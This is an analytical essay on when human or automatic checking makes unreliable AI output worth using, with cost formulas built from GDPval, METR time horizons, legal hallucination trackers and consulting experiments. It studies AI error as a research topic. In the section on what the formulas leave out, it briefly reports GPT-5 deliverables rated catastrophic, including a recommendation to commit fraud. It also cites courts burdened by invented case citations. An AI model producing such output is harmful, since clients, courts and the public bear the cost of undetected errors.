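# Cheap verification and human checking as substitutes for AI reliability

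## Reliability, checking and the milestones at issue

AI systems make mistakes, so many people who use them for work check the output and redo whatever is wrong. Checking takes time and sometimes misses errors, so it can substitute for reliability in only some kinds of work. Which kinds of work these are affects how much today's systems are worth. It also affects forecasts of when AI will transform the economy, because only some of those forecasts are about AI that works without human help.

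Take a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs programs by itself, and suppose it fails on half the jobs that a software team gives it. The team has a good test suite, a set of small programs that run the software and compare the results with the right ones. Ten jobs go to the agent overnight, each of them four hours' work for a developer. The tests take a few minutes. By morning five changes have failed, and the developers spend half an hour reading each of the five that passed. Even if they then do the failed five by hand, the ten jobs have cost them 22.5 hours instead of 40. (This supposes that the tests caught every failure, and real test suites do miss some.)

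Suppose a law firm uses a research tool with the same failure rate. It writes ten memos, each of which would take an associate four hours, and five contain a serious error, such as an invented case or a real case that does not support the point. The memos don't show which five are wrong, so the associate has to open the cited cases in all ten and read enough of each to see whether it supports the point. If that takes three hours a memo, and the bad memos need rewriting from scratch, the ten memos take 50 hours, compared with 40 without the tool.

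For legal research, 50% reliability is now a pessimistic assumption. Magesh (2025) found Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research accurate on 42% of queries, but those tests date from 2024. In a study covered by Legal Cheek (2025), AI tools averaged 80% on accuracy and lawyers 71%, though lawyers did better on four of the ten question types. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compared eight systems that answer legal questions from retrieved documents. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim, depending on the system and the body of law. Better tools help the firm less than one might expect, because the bad memos are still unmarked. At 80% reliability, the associate still spends 30 hours checking, and the total comes to 38 hours against 40. According to a study reported by Legal Dive, lawyers using real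 products may likewise have to verify every proposition and citation, which reduces the promised savings.

The central claim is that the usefulness of an AI system depends on its reliability, the cost of checking its work and the cost of an error that nobody catches. A system with low reliability can therefore still have large economic effects. The simplest version of the argument, from Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, is that an unreliable AI solution is fine if verifying it is far easier than generating it. For some tasks, though, even high reliability may not be enough. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, notes that some tasks need success rates of 98% or more to be worth automating, because errors in them are serious and hard to see.

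### Terms

*Reliability* is the probability that one attempt by an AI system at a given kind of task yields an acceptable result. It varies so much by task that a single figure for "the reliability of AI" would mean very little. At OpenAI, agents' estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

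It also matters that the definition concerns one attempt. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 performed on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The chance that a second attempt succeeds therefore depends on the task, and on many of the failed tasks retrying gains nothing.

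*Verification*, or checking, is any procedure for deciding whether an output is acceptable before anyone uses it. An *automatic check* is one that a machine runs under fixed rules, such as a test suite or a program that checks mathematical proofs. For checks by people, the natural measure of effort is the *review share*, which is the time a person needs to check an output divided by the time the same person would need to do the task unaided. The developer who takes half an hour to read a change that would take four hours to write has a review share of one eighth, and the associate has a review share of three quarters. *Caveat Lector* (2024) advised lawyers to make a similar comparison, between the resources needed to verify a generated text and those needed to write it in the traditional way. A lawyer who can verify only by redoing the work, one of the options in *From Process to Evidence*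 (2026), has a review share of about 1 and saves no time.

A *false pass* is a wrong output that a checker accepts, and an *escaped error* is an error still present in the work when someone uses it. A bug that the tests miss is a false pass, but it never becomes an escaped error if a colleague spots it the next day. Work that nobody checked can contain many escaped errors and no false passes. In one public case, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error.

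*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203, the filing cited a real authority for a claim that the authority does not support. The tracker lists only known failures and does not count filings without hallucinations, so it cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

The harm done by an undetected error is hard to measure. Demir scores systems for choosing legal citations by a formula in which each wrong citation counts *k* times as much as an unnecessary human review. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of *k* for legal research, so tries values of 1, 5 and 10. Errors also burden people other than the filer. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, describe judges and clerks spending large resources on tracking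 down invented cases. Penalties shift some of that burden back to the filer. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that attorneys check AI-written briefs because the consequences of not checking are worse for them than the work of checking. The tracker's numbers suggest that the threat of penalties does not deter everyone.

Finally, a *checked assistant* is an AI system whose outputs a person or an automatic check accepts or rejects before use, while an *autonomous worker* is one whose outputs people use without checking each one. The same model can be used either way. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, where leading means completing most of a task under human supervision. OpenAI's success rates count tasks that agents finished without human intervention,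 so those rates and the 26% figure are not interchangeable.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

A sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Factoring is a more extreme case. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but a computer can multiply a candidate pair and compare the result with the product in a split second. Cook points out that the security of the internet depends on this gap.

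The gap between the work of solving a task and the work of checking an answer is the same whether the candidate answers come from an AI, a person or a random process. Some tasks have no such gap. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum often takes as much work as computing it.

How easy work is to check depends on the tools available as well as the task. Wei observes that an answer key makes a competition maths problem trivial to check, and that test cases with ample coverage do the same for code that would be tedious to read. Writing the tests takes effort, but a team can spread that effort over every later change.

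Checking legal citations also depends on the tools available. Liu and colleagues sort citation errors into five kinds. A database lookup is enough to find a case that does not exist or a case name that does not match its reference. Finding wrong page numbers, misquotations and misrepresented holdings requires access to the opinion itself. When Liu and colleagues gave a GPT-5 agent search tools and a set of briefs with planted errors, it caught every non-existent case but only 18.2% of the wrong page references. They attribute the low figure to free public databases, which often leave out the official page numbers. A lawyer with a commercial subscription can check the same references more easily.

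### AI agents in late 2026

METR rates agents by their *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human expert time, at which its fitted curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. By May 2026 the best agents were becoming too capable for METR's tests. That month METR added an early figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours, or two working days, are unreliable with its current tasks. So agents often finish software tasks that would take a person a day or more, at least when the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, as METR's do.

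Ordinary assignments are messier, and agents fail at them often enough that checking matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents perform in the company's own research. The Rundown AI reports its main estimates. In October, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35% over the same period. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

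The gap between benchmarks and office work looks even wider when the standard of success is stricter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the lengths of tasks that agents can complete with 80% success. For matched models, the lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times the figure from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times the figure from Google's. Naam considers the objection that some of the internal tasks were impossible. If many were, the ratios overstate the gap, because impossible tasks lower the task length at 80% success much more than the length at 50%.

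People still give these agents long jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's agent Codex that the company's economists helped write, found that active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Such heavy use is what one would expect if users find most failures easy to deal with, though it doesn't prove that the work was good.

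Reliability is also rising unevenly. Much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and so needs a quick way to recognise success. Wei proposes as a law that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 2026, fits this pattern. It included more open-ended work, such as designing new evaluations of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although the newest models had moved from clearly below the bar to around it within a year. If Wei is right, AI will become reliable soonest at tasks that people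 can already check easily, while hard-to-check tasks will go longer without either reliable AI or easy checking.

### The milestones that forecasters date

Forecasts about AI usually attach a year to a named milestone. *Transformative AI* is AI that affects the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did, however it does so. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people across most or all intellectual work. *Full automation* means that machines can do all the tasks in an occupation, or in every occupation, without human help. Forecasters define these milestones differently, particularly in how much reliability and autonomy they require. Millions of AI assistants that sped up most office work while people checked their output might count as transformative AI, but they would not meet a definition that requires work without human help.

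The reliability a milestone requires can shift its date by months. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months and that 80% horizons were roughly one-fifth as long. Growing fivefold takes about 2.3 doublings, so by a rough calculation agents reach any given task length at 80% reliability some 16 months after they reach it at 50%. With the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America cites, the delay is about nine months.

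For work that needs 98% success, extending the same curve gives a horizon around 90 times shorter, and a delay of nearly four years at the slower pace or a little over two at the faster. The 98% figures are only illustrative. METR warns that its data cannot support estimates at 99%, and that even the 80% horizon partly reflects the shape of the curve it chose to fit. There is little doubt, however, that requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon. The research group Epoch AI also concludes that the effect is strong enough to shrink a one-hour horizon more than tenfold.

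Other assumptions can shift a forecast by much more than the 16-month correction. METR points out that in the timelines model of AI Futures, a forecasting group, a single parameter for how sharply time-horizon growth speeds up can move the first "Automated Coder" anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

An autonomy condition also changes the forecast by removing the checker. The coding agent in the opening example already saves its team 17.5 hours in 40 while failing half the time, because the tests and the developers catch its failures before they reach the finished product. Without them, half of what the team ships would be broken. Two forecasters who agree on everything AI systems will be able to do in 2030 can still name different years for their milestones if one counts work that people checked and the other doesn't.

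## What it costs to generate, check and redo

The developers and the associate in the opening examples all let the AI system try, checked the result, and redid by hand whatever failed. The time this takes depends on four numbers, and OpenAI has measured all four for a broad range of office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which call for work such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. For 220 of them, experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled versions by a model and a human professional.

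The four numbers are:

- *H*, the time a professional needs to do the task unaided. It averages 404 minutes over the 220 tasks, going by the professionals' own reports, which other reviewers validated.
- *M*, the time the model takes to produce its version, typically a few minutes.
- *R*, the time an expert needs to review that version. The graders took 109 minutes on average.
- *w*, the acceptance rate, meaning the share of the model's versions that the expert is willing to use. Patwardhan and colleagues use the model's win rate against the human professional.

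### One try, or as many as it takes

Suppose the expert gives the model a single try. The model runs for *M* minutes and the expert reads for *R* minutes, whatever the verdict turns out to be. With probability 1 − *w* the expert rejects the draft and does the whole task by hand, which takes another *H* minutes. The expected time is therefore

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

Alternatively, the expert can keep rejecting drafts and running the model again until one is good enough. Each round costs *M* + *R*. If every attempt has the same chance *w* of success, it takes 1/*w* rounds on average to get an acceptable draft, just as it takes six throws on average to roll a six. The expected time is then

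(*M* + *R*)/*w*.

Using the model once saves time if *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H* is less than *H*, which simplifies to *M* + *R* < *wH*. Unlimited retries save time if (*M* + *R*)/*w* is less than *H*, and that rearranges to the same inequality. So both workflows break even at the same acceptance rate:

*w* = (*M* + *R*)/*H*.

This makes sense if one thinks of each round as a bet in which the expert spends *M* + *R* minutes for a chance *w* of avoiding *H* minutes of work. After a failure, the expert faces the same task with the same odds, so if the first bet was worth taking, the next one is too. If the expert gives up after *n* failed tries, the expected time is a weighted average of *H* and (*M* + *R*)/*w*, with a weight of (1 − *w*)^*n* on *H*. Allowing more tries therefore reduces the expected time if (*M* + *R*)/*w* is less than *H*, and increases it if (*M* + *R*)/*w* is more than *H*.

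Since *M* is so small, the break-even acceptance rate is roughly the review share, *R*/*H*. For the law firm's associate that was 75%, which is why even a tool with 80% reliability saved little time. On GDPval the review share is 27%, so a much less reliable tool could still save time.

### The numbers from GDPval

GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes for a task, so on its own it is 90 times as fast as the professional. Its acceptance rate was 39%. With one try, the expert spends 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes on the average task, which is 1.12 times the unaided speed. With unlimited retries it is 113.5/0.39 = 291 minutes, or 1.39 times the unaided speed. Patwardhan and colleagues give the same figures for three older OpenAI models:

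| Model | Acceptance rate | Speed of the model alone | Speed with one try, then redo | Speed with unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o was the fastest of the four models and the only one that made the expert slower. Its acceptance rate was less than half of the break-even rate, so trying it once raises the expected time from 404 minutes by hand to 464. Retrying until GPT-4o got it right would take 882 minutes. o4-mini is just above break-even and saves almost no time.

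The results in money are a little better. The professional's time costs \$361 a task and the review costs \$86. Using GPT-5 cuts the cost of the work by a factor of 1.18 with one try and 1.63 with retries. A GPT-5 attempt costs about 76 cents, less than a hundredth of the cost of the review, so a free model would barely change the total.

The rate at which experts accept the work matters far more. With one try, each percentage point added to that rate saves 1% of *H*, or four minutes a task. Halving review time would save 54 minutes, as much as raising the acceptance rate by 13 points.

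All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and acceptance rates have risen a lot since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that experts rated GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than the professional's in 70.9% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and also lists results for competitors' models. The table below applies the same formulas to these rates. It keeps the original paper's 404 and 109 minutes and assumes that every model is as fast as GPT-5, so the speeds are rough estimates.

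| Model | Wins or ties | Speed with one try, then redo | Speed with unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 1.6× | 2.4× |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 1.7× | 2.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 2.1× | 2.9× |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 2.2× | 3.0× |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 2.3× | 3.0× |

In well under a year, the gain from one try went from 12% to more than 100%. Part of this increase depends on counting ties as acceptable. The original calculation also counted them, since OpenAI reports that GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% of the time and clearly won 35.5%. But GPT-5.2 tied much more often than GPT-5. If the expert accepted only GPT-5.2's clear wins, at 49.8%, one try would make the work about 1.3 times as fast instead of 1.7 times.

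In another respect the win rate is too strict, because an expert wants a usable draft, which needn't be better than a colleague's. Patwardhan and colleagues asked further experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human version. In about 29% of these ratings, the experts called the work "bad" or "catastrophic". In 23%, they disagreed with the original grader and preferred the model's version. In the rest, nearly half, they found the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. If the expert rejects only the bad and catastrophic work, GPT-5's acceptance rate is roughly 82%, and one try gives a speedup of 2.2 times. Accepting any usable draft, instead of only those as good as a professional's, therefore helps about as much as replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.4.

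### The ceiling on speedup

Even a perfect model would leave the expert with a lot to do. If *w* is 100%, both formulas reduce to *M* + *R*, because the expert still reviews every output. The speedup therefore can't exceed

*H*/(*M* + *R*),

which for GPT-5's running time is 404/113.5, or about 3.6. This is Amdahl's law from computing: the part of a job that a tool does not speed up limits the speedup of the whole. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, contrasts the cap of 3.6 with OpenAI's announcement of GDPval, which described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts. The larger figure leaves out the time an expert spends on reviewing the output and redoing what fails.

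With unlimited retries, the speedup is *w* times the maximum of 3.6. GPT-5.5, with a *w* of 84.9%, would already reach 3.0. A flawless successor would save the expert another 20 minutes a task and reach 3.6, which even more capable models could not exceed.

This also means that the lack of published acceptance rates for the newest models matters little. OpenAI's July launch post, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), gives only an Elo score, a chess-style rating that ranks models against one another. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, a ranking that Claude Opus 5.5 leads, also uses Elo scores. The formulas can't use these scores. But any model whose work experts accept more often than GPT-5.5's must land between 3.0 and 3.6 with retries, if its running time and the review time stay the same.

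Those two conditions may not hold. OpenAI put GPT-5.2 at more than 11 times the speed of a professional, so it may take up to 37 minutes a task. At 37 minutes, the ceiling falls to 2.8 if the expert sits and waits. (If the expert does something else in the meantime, *M* costs almost nothing and the ceiling is 3.7.)

The review time is also uncertain. GDPval's graders had to rank at least two deliverables and justify the ranking, so an expert who reads a single draft may need less than 109 minutes. *H* may be too low. The formula uses 6.7 hours, but the paper's summary statistics list a mean completion time of 9.49 hours for the 220 tasks, which would raise the ceiling to about 5. Neither correction brings the ceiling close to 90.

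To get past the ceiling, people have to review faster or stop reviewing every output. If better tools cut review time from 109 minutes to 11, the ceiling would rise to 26.

A hypothetical example shows how much review time matters. Suppose a system runs for 4.5 minutes, like GPT-5, and is right only one time in twenty, but an expert can check each answer in one minute. Each round takes 5.5 minutes and the expert needs twenty rounds on average, so an accepted result takes 110 minutes. If another system has the same run time and is always right, but its work takes 109 minutes to review, the total is about the same, at 113.5 minutes.

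The unreliable system even takes less of the expert's time. Only 20 of its 110 minutes are spent checking, and the other 90 are machine time, which can run overnight or on several computers at once. But the comparison assumes a one-minute check that never passes a wrong answer, which is a demanding assumption when 19 in 20 answers are wrong.

### Cost-of-pass

When a machine does the checking, *R* is close to zero and the main expense is running the model. For this case, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) propose a measure called cost-of-pass in *Cost-of-Pass*. It is the expected amount of money needed to get one correct answer, calculated by dividing the expected cost of one attempt by the probability that the attempt succeeds. This is the formula for unlimited retries, with dollars in place of minutes and no charge for review, and it also assumes that attempts are independent. If a model never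 solves a problem, its cost-of-pass for that problem is infinite.

Erol and colleagues treat a human expert as another way to get the answer, with a success rate of about 100% and a price equal to the expert's pay. The *frontier cost-of-pass* for a problem is the lowest cost among the available models and the expert. A model is worth using on a problem when its cost-of-pass is below the expert's price. This is another form of the break-even condition from GDPval.

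The study compared ten models from 2024 and early 2025 on six sets of test questions, each time pairing one model with the expert and taking the cheaper option for every problem. On two-digit addition, the small model Llama-3.1-8B cost about a two-hundredth of a cent per correct answer, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost roughly 400 times as much. On the AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, pairing the expert with the reasoning model o3-mini brought the average cost of a correct answer down to \$2.03, compared with \$14.67 for the lightweight GPT-4o mini, even though reasoning models charge more per token (the units of text in which providers bill). On hard problems, a model with cheaper attempts can cost more per correct answer because so many of its attempts fail.

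The prices are long out of date. For complex quantitative problems, the frontier cost halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025, mostly because of new models. Common techniques for getting more out of an existing model, such as asking it several times and taking the most frequent answer, rarely improved accuracy enough to justify the extra cost.

These test questions come with known answers, so nobody has to pay an expert to check an attempt. GDPval has no such answer key. If checking were free there, GPT-5 would produce an acceptable deliverable for \$0.76/0.39, or about \$2. Adding the \$86 review to every attempt raises that to about \$222. The professional charges \$361, so human review reduces GPT-5's price advantage from a factor of about 180 to 1.6.

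### What the formulas leave out

The GDPval formulas count time from when the model starts running, which leaves out the time spent writing the prompt. In real work that can take a while, because the expert has information about the client or the files that the model lacks. Lijo's version of the ceiling therefore adds the time spent specifying the task to the time spent waiting and checking. One try with GPT-5 saves the expert 44 minutes on the average task, so an expert who spends 44 minutes explaining the job gains nothing. Explaining less saves time, but when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 struggled to work out the missing context and did worse.

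In the formulas, the expert also discards a rejected draft and starts over, but repairing the draft would often be quicker. In a later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues sort the graders' written reasons by type of failure. For GPT-5, omitted content and broken formatting each appeared in about 5% of all samples, and factual errors in about 2%. An expert can often add a missing section or fix a broken layout without redoing the analysis.

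If a rejected draft saves the expert half the work, the speedup from trying GPT-5 once rises from 1.12 times to 1.7 times. Even GPT-4o, which made the expert slower, breaks even once its rejected drafts save about a sixth of the job. Leaving out this saving is probably the omission that makes the formulas most pessimistic, at least for work that people can fix piece by piece. A rejected draft won't save much if it is, for example, a financial model built on the wrong assumption.

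Patwardhan and colleagues point out two more ways in which their method understates the benefit of using a model. An expert who retries will usually change the prompt to fix what went wrong, so later attempts should succeed more often, and reviewing gets faster as the expert gets to know the task. They also leave out any review of the human professional's work, although many firms would have a supervisor read it. If that review also took 109 minutes, the task would take 513 minutes without a model, and the ceiling would rise from 3.6 to 4.5.

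Other omissions make the models look better than they are. Failures cluster on particular tasks, so retrying helps less than the formula for unlimited retries implies. The formulas also treat the expert's verdict as correct. Pairs of GDPval graders judging the same comparison agreed only 71% of the time, so an expert will accept some drafts that a colleague would have sent back.

Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the cost of mistakes that get through, which they acknowledge can be very expensive in some fields. Their raters called about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables catastrophic, for reasons such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. That is about one in 55 of all GPT-5's deliverables. By these formulas, an expert who skims each draft for ten minutes would look far more productive than one who reads for 109 minutes, even if the skimmer let a catastrophic draft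 go out.

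## How much checking is worth doing

Even an expert who reads a draft for 109 minutes will miss some errors, and one who skims it for ten will miss more. Whether the longer read is worth the time depends on how many more errors it finds and how much harm those errors would have done. Lijo, an independent researcher, compares checking a draft to looking for a target that may not be there, and uses a model from search theory, which B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s.

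### When to stop checking

Suppose an AI draft contains an error with probability *q*, and a person checks it for *V* minutes. Three other numbers matter:

- *κ* (kappa), the average time it takes to find an error that is there.
- *R*, the time it takes to repair an error once someone has found it. (In the GDPval formulas *R* meant review time, which is *V* here.)
- *c*, the cost of an escaped error, in minutes of somebody's work.

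The chance of finding an existing error within *V* minutes is 1 − exp(−*V*/*κ*). If *κ* is 5 minutes, the first five minutes of checking find 63% of errors, and each further five minutes find 63% of what is left. The expected total cost of checking, repairs and escaped errors is

*V* + *qR*(1 − exp(−*V*/*κ*)) + *qc* exp(−*V*/*κ*).

After *V* minutes, the chance that the draft contains an error that the person hasn't found is *q* exp(−*V*/*κ*). If there is one, another minute finds it with a probability of roughly 1/*κ*, which saves *c* − *R* minutes. So another minute of checking pays for itself as long as the chance of a remaining error is above

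*q*† = *κ*/(*c* − *R*).

Lijo's example has *κ* = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, so an escaped error takes ten hours to fix. The threshold *q*† is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. If fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error, even the first minute of checking saves less than a minute on average. If more do, the person should check until the chance of a remaining error has fallen to 0.85%, which takes *κ* ln(*q*/*q*†) minutes. The table applies this rule to a range of error rates.

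| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of errors found | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.4 min | 98% | 0.85% |
| 30% | 17.8 min | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | none | 0.5% |

Between the first row and the fifth, the AI's error rate falls by a factor of fifty, but the finished work gets no better. The improvement only saves time, because the point at which to stop checking depends on *κ*, *c* and *R* but not on *q*. The finished work improves only once the AI's error rate drops below the threshold and checking stops.

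This makes the speedup ceiling implied by the GDPval figures look less rigid, because in Lijo's model a sensible expert reviews less as the AI improves. But checking time falls slowly as the error rate drops. With *κ* at 5 minutes, cutting the error rate from 30% to 3% saves 11.5 minutes of checking. A further cut to 0.3% would save less, because the expert stops checking before the error rate gets that low.

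Making errors easier to find improves both speed and quality. If *κ* falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, the threshold halves to 0.42%, and so does the rate of escaped errors. For drafts that are wrong 10% of the time, the best checking time also falls, from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. *The Checking Problem* (2026) similarly advises regulated firms to ask vendors whether a tool can detect its own errors and whether a reader can trace its citations, rather than how accurate it is.

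The constant rate of escaped errors depends on several assumptions. A draft has at most one error that matters, and repairs always work. The checker knows the AI's true error rate, takes into account all the harm an error would do, and sets the checking time in advance. If the checker instead stops at the first error found, a better AI leads to slightly more escaped errors: 0.84% of drafts at an error rate of 2%, compared with 0.60% at 30%. The model also assumes that a search is never quite complete, but some real searches are. Someone who compares all nine figures in a brief with their sources may well miss no errors.

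The most doubtful assumption seems to be that *κ* stays the same as the AI improves. A better AI probably makes fewer obvious mistakes, so those that remain may take longer to find. If *κ* doubled, so would the threshold, and a careful checker would let through twice as many errors as before. Lijo has not tested the constant escape rate on people, so it is best treated as a prediction.

### The cost of trusting the AI too much

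Suppose 30% of drafts contain an error, but the checker believes only 3% do. They spend 6.3 minutes checking each draft instead of 17.8, and 8.5% of drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%. This saves about 12 minutes per draft in checking and repairs, but the additional missed errors lose about 46 minutes per draft, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

Someone who underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m*, but still checks a little, adds *κ*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes to the total. Overestimating the error rate wastes much less time. Someone who thinks it is ten times higher than it is loses only about 7 minutes per draft. Someone who is unsure of the error rate should therefore lean towards checking too much.

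The exact figures depend on the exponential formula, but the general result holds for any formula in which the chance of finding an error grows with checking time. A person who trusts the AI more will spend no more time checking and will let through at least as many errors. Lijo also found that over-trust made AI reviewers faster and worse. A firm that times its staff without auditing their work may therefore conclude that the people who trust the AI too much are its most productive.

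### How many audits it takes to stop checking

Nobody knows an AI system's error rate on a particular kind of work until someone has thoroughly checked a sample of it. If the true rate were *q*†, the chance that *k* drafts would all be free of errors would be (1 − *q*†)^*k*. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *q*†, one needs enough error-free drafts to bring this chance down to 5%. That takes about 3/*q*† drafts, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. In Lijo's example, it takes 352 consecutive error-free drafts.

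Even a good system will often fail this test. By the same formula, a system with half the threshold error rate would complete 352 drafts without an error only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the threshold rate would do so about 74% of the time. With *κ* at 5 minutes, an audit that finds 99% of errors also takes 23 minutes a draft, or 135 hours for the whole sample. The result covers only one kind of task, and if the vendor updates the system, its error rate may change and the count has to start again.

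The required sample grows with the time lost to an escaped error. If that were 100 hours instead of ten, the threshold would be about 0.08% and the sample would need nearly 3,600 clean drafts. When an error would waste a lot of time, people may have good reason to keep checking long after the AI has become reliable enough to work unchecked, because they can't yet show that it has.

### The break-even price of an error

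The threshold depends on *c*, which is often unknown, as it was for Demir's legal citations. Lijo suggests instead calculating how harmful an error would have to be for the tool to stop being worth using. This *break-even price* is the time the tool saves per task divided by the number of additional escaped errors per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks has a break-even price of 18/0.03, or 600 minutes. If an escaped error does more harm than losing 600 minutes of work, people are better off without the tool. The calculation requires only timings and an audit of the finished work, both with and without the tool, and no theory of how people check.

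*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) provides the data for one such calculation. It reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use the April 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. About half of the consultants worked on developing a new shoe, a task that suited GPT-4. Those who had GPT-4 worked faster and produced better answers, so there was no trade-off between speed and quality on this task.

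The other 373 consultants worked on a case that the researchers and the firm had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. They had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the accompanying interview notes contained details that changed the answer.

| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Break-even price of an error |
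|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 min | – |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 min | 49 min |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 min | 47 min |

GPT-4 was worth using on this case only if someone could catch and undo a wrong recommendation in less than about 48 minutes. That seems unlikely for strategic advice to a chief executive, since working through the whole case by hand took 38 minutes. The estimate is rough, because sampling error in the accuracy gap alone puts the break-even time for the last group anywhere between about 33 and 83 minutes, but even 83 minutes is very little time to catch and undo such a mistake.

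Over-trust could explain the result, but Lijo points out that low stakes could too, because a wrong answer in an experiment harms no client. Even a consultant who knew exactly how unreliable GPT-4 was might have checked very little. The best and worst performers could expect consequences for their bonuses, though, and the firm did not reward speed. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but one that varied the stakes, or told people the error rate, could.

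Dell'Acqua and colleagues also asked graders who did not know the right answer to score each recommendation's coherence from 1 to 10. Wrong recommendations from consultants without AI averaged 5.3. Those from consultants with GPT-4 scored roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points higher, after adjusting for differences between the consultants. This somewhat supports the worry about *κ*, since a well-argued mistake probably takes the next reader longer to find.

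The experiment used one difficult case and a model from 2023, and current systems might well solve that case. The result provides little evidence about how often consultants run into tasks their tools can't do.

### When someone else pays for the error

So far the checker has counted the full cost of an escaped error, but employees usually bear only part of it. If the employee in Lijo's example bears a tenth of the 600 minutes and the employer or a client bears the rest, the employee's threshold is 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. If 5% of drafts contain an error, the employee is better off not checking, although the employer would want the employee to spend almost nine minutes checking each draft. An employee who bears less than 2.5% of the cost has no reason to check, even if every draft contains an error.

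Organisations can be in the same position. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proves, within its own model, that an organisation will build no capacity for human checking if it bears too small a share of the harm from errors.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, study employees who also choose whether to use the AI. In their model, an employee gains when the work succeeds, loses when it fails and dislikes effort. The employer has more at stake and gives the employee's effort less weight than the employee does. Employees differ in how fast they do the work by hand and how good they are at finding the AI's errors. An employee who finds an error redoes the task by hand.

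Each employee either works by hand, uses the AI's output unchecked, or uses it after checking. Mixing these has no advantage, because the employee's net gain from the AI is proportional to the share of work handed over. If handing over some of the work is worthwhile, so is handing over all of it. Two employees with almost the same skills can therefore behave very differently.

The worked example in the paper has an employee who gets tasks right 75% of the time and an AI that gets them right 65% of the time. Putting different employees into its formulas gives these results:

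- An employee of middling speed who is poor at checking uses the AI unchecked. The effort saved is worth more to the employee than the extra failures cost, but the employer now gets correct work 65% of the time instead of 75%.
- An employee who is equally fast but good at checking finds about half of the AI's errors. The success rate rises to 79%.
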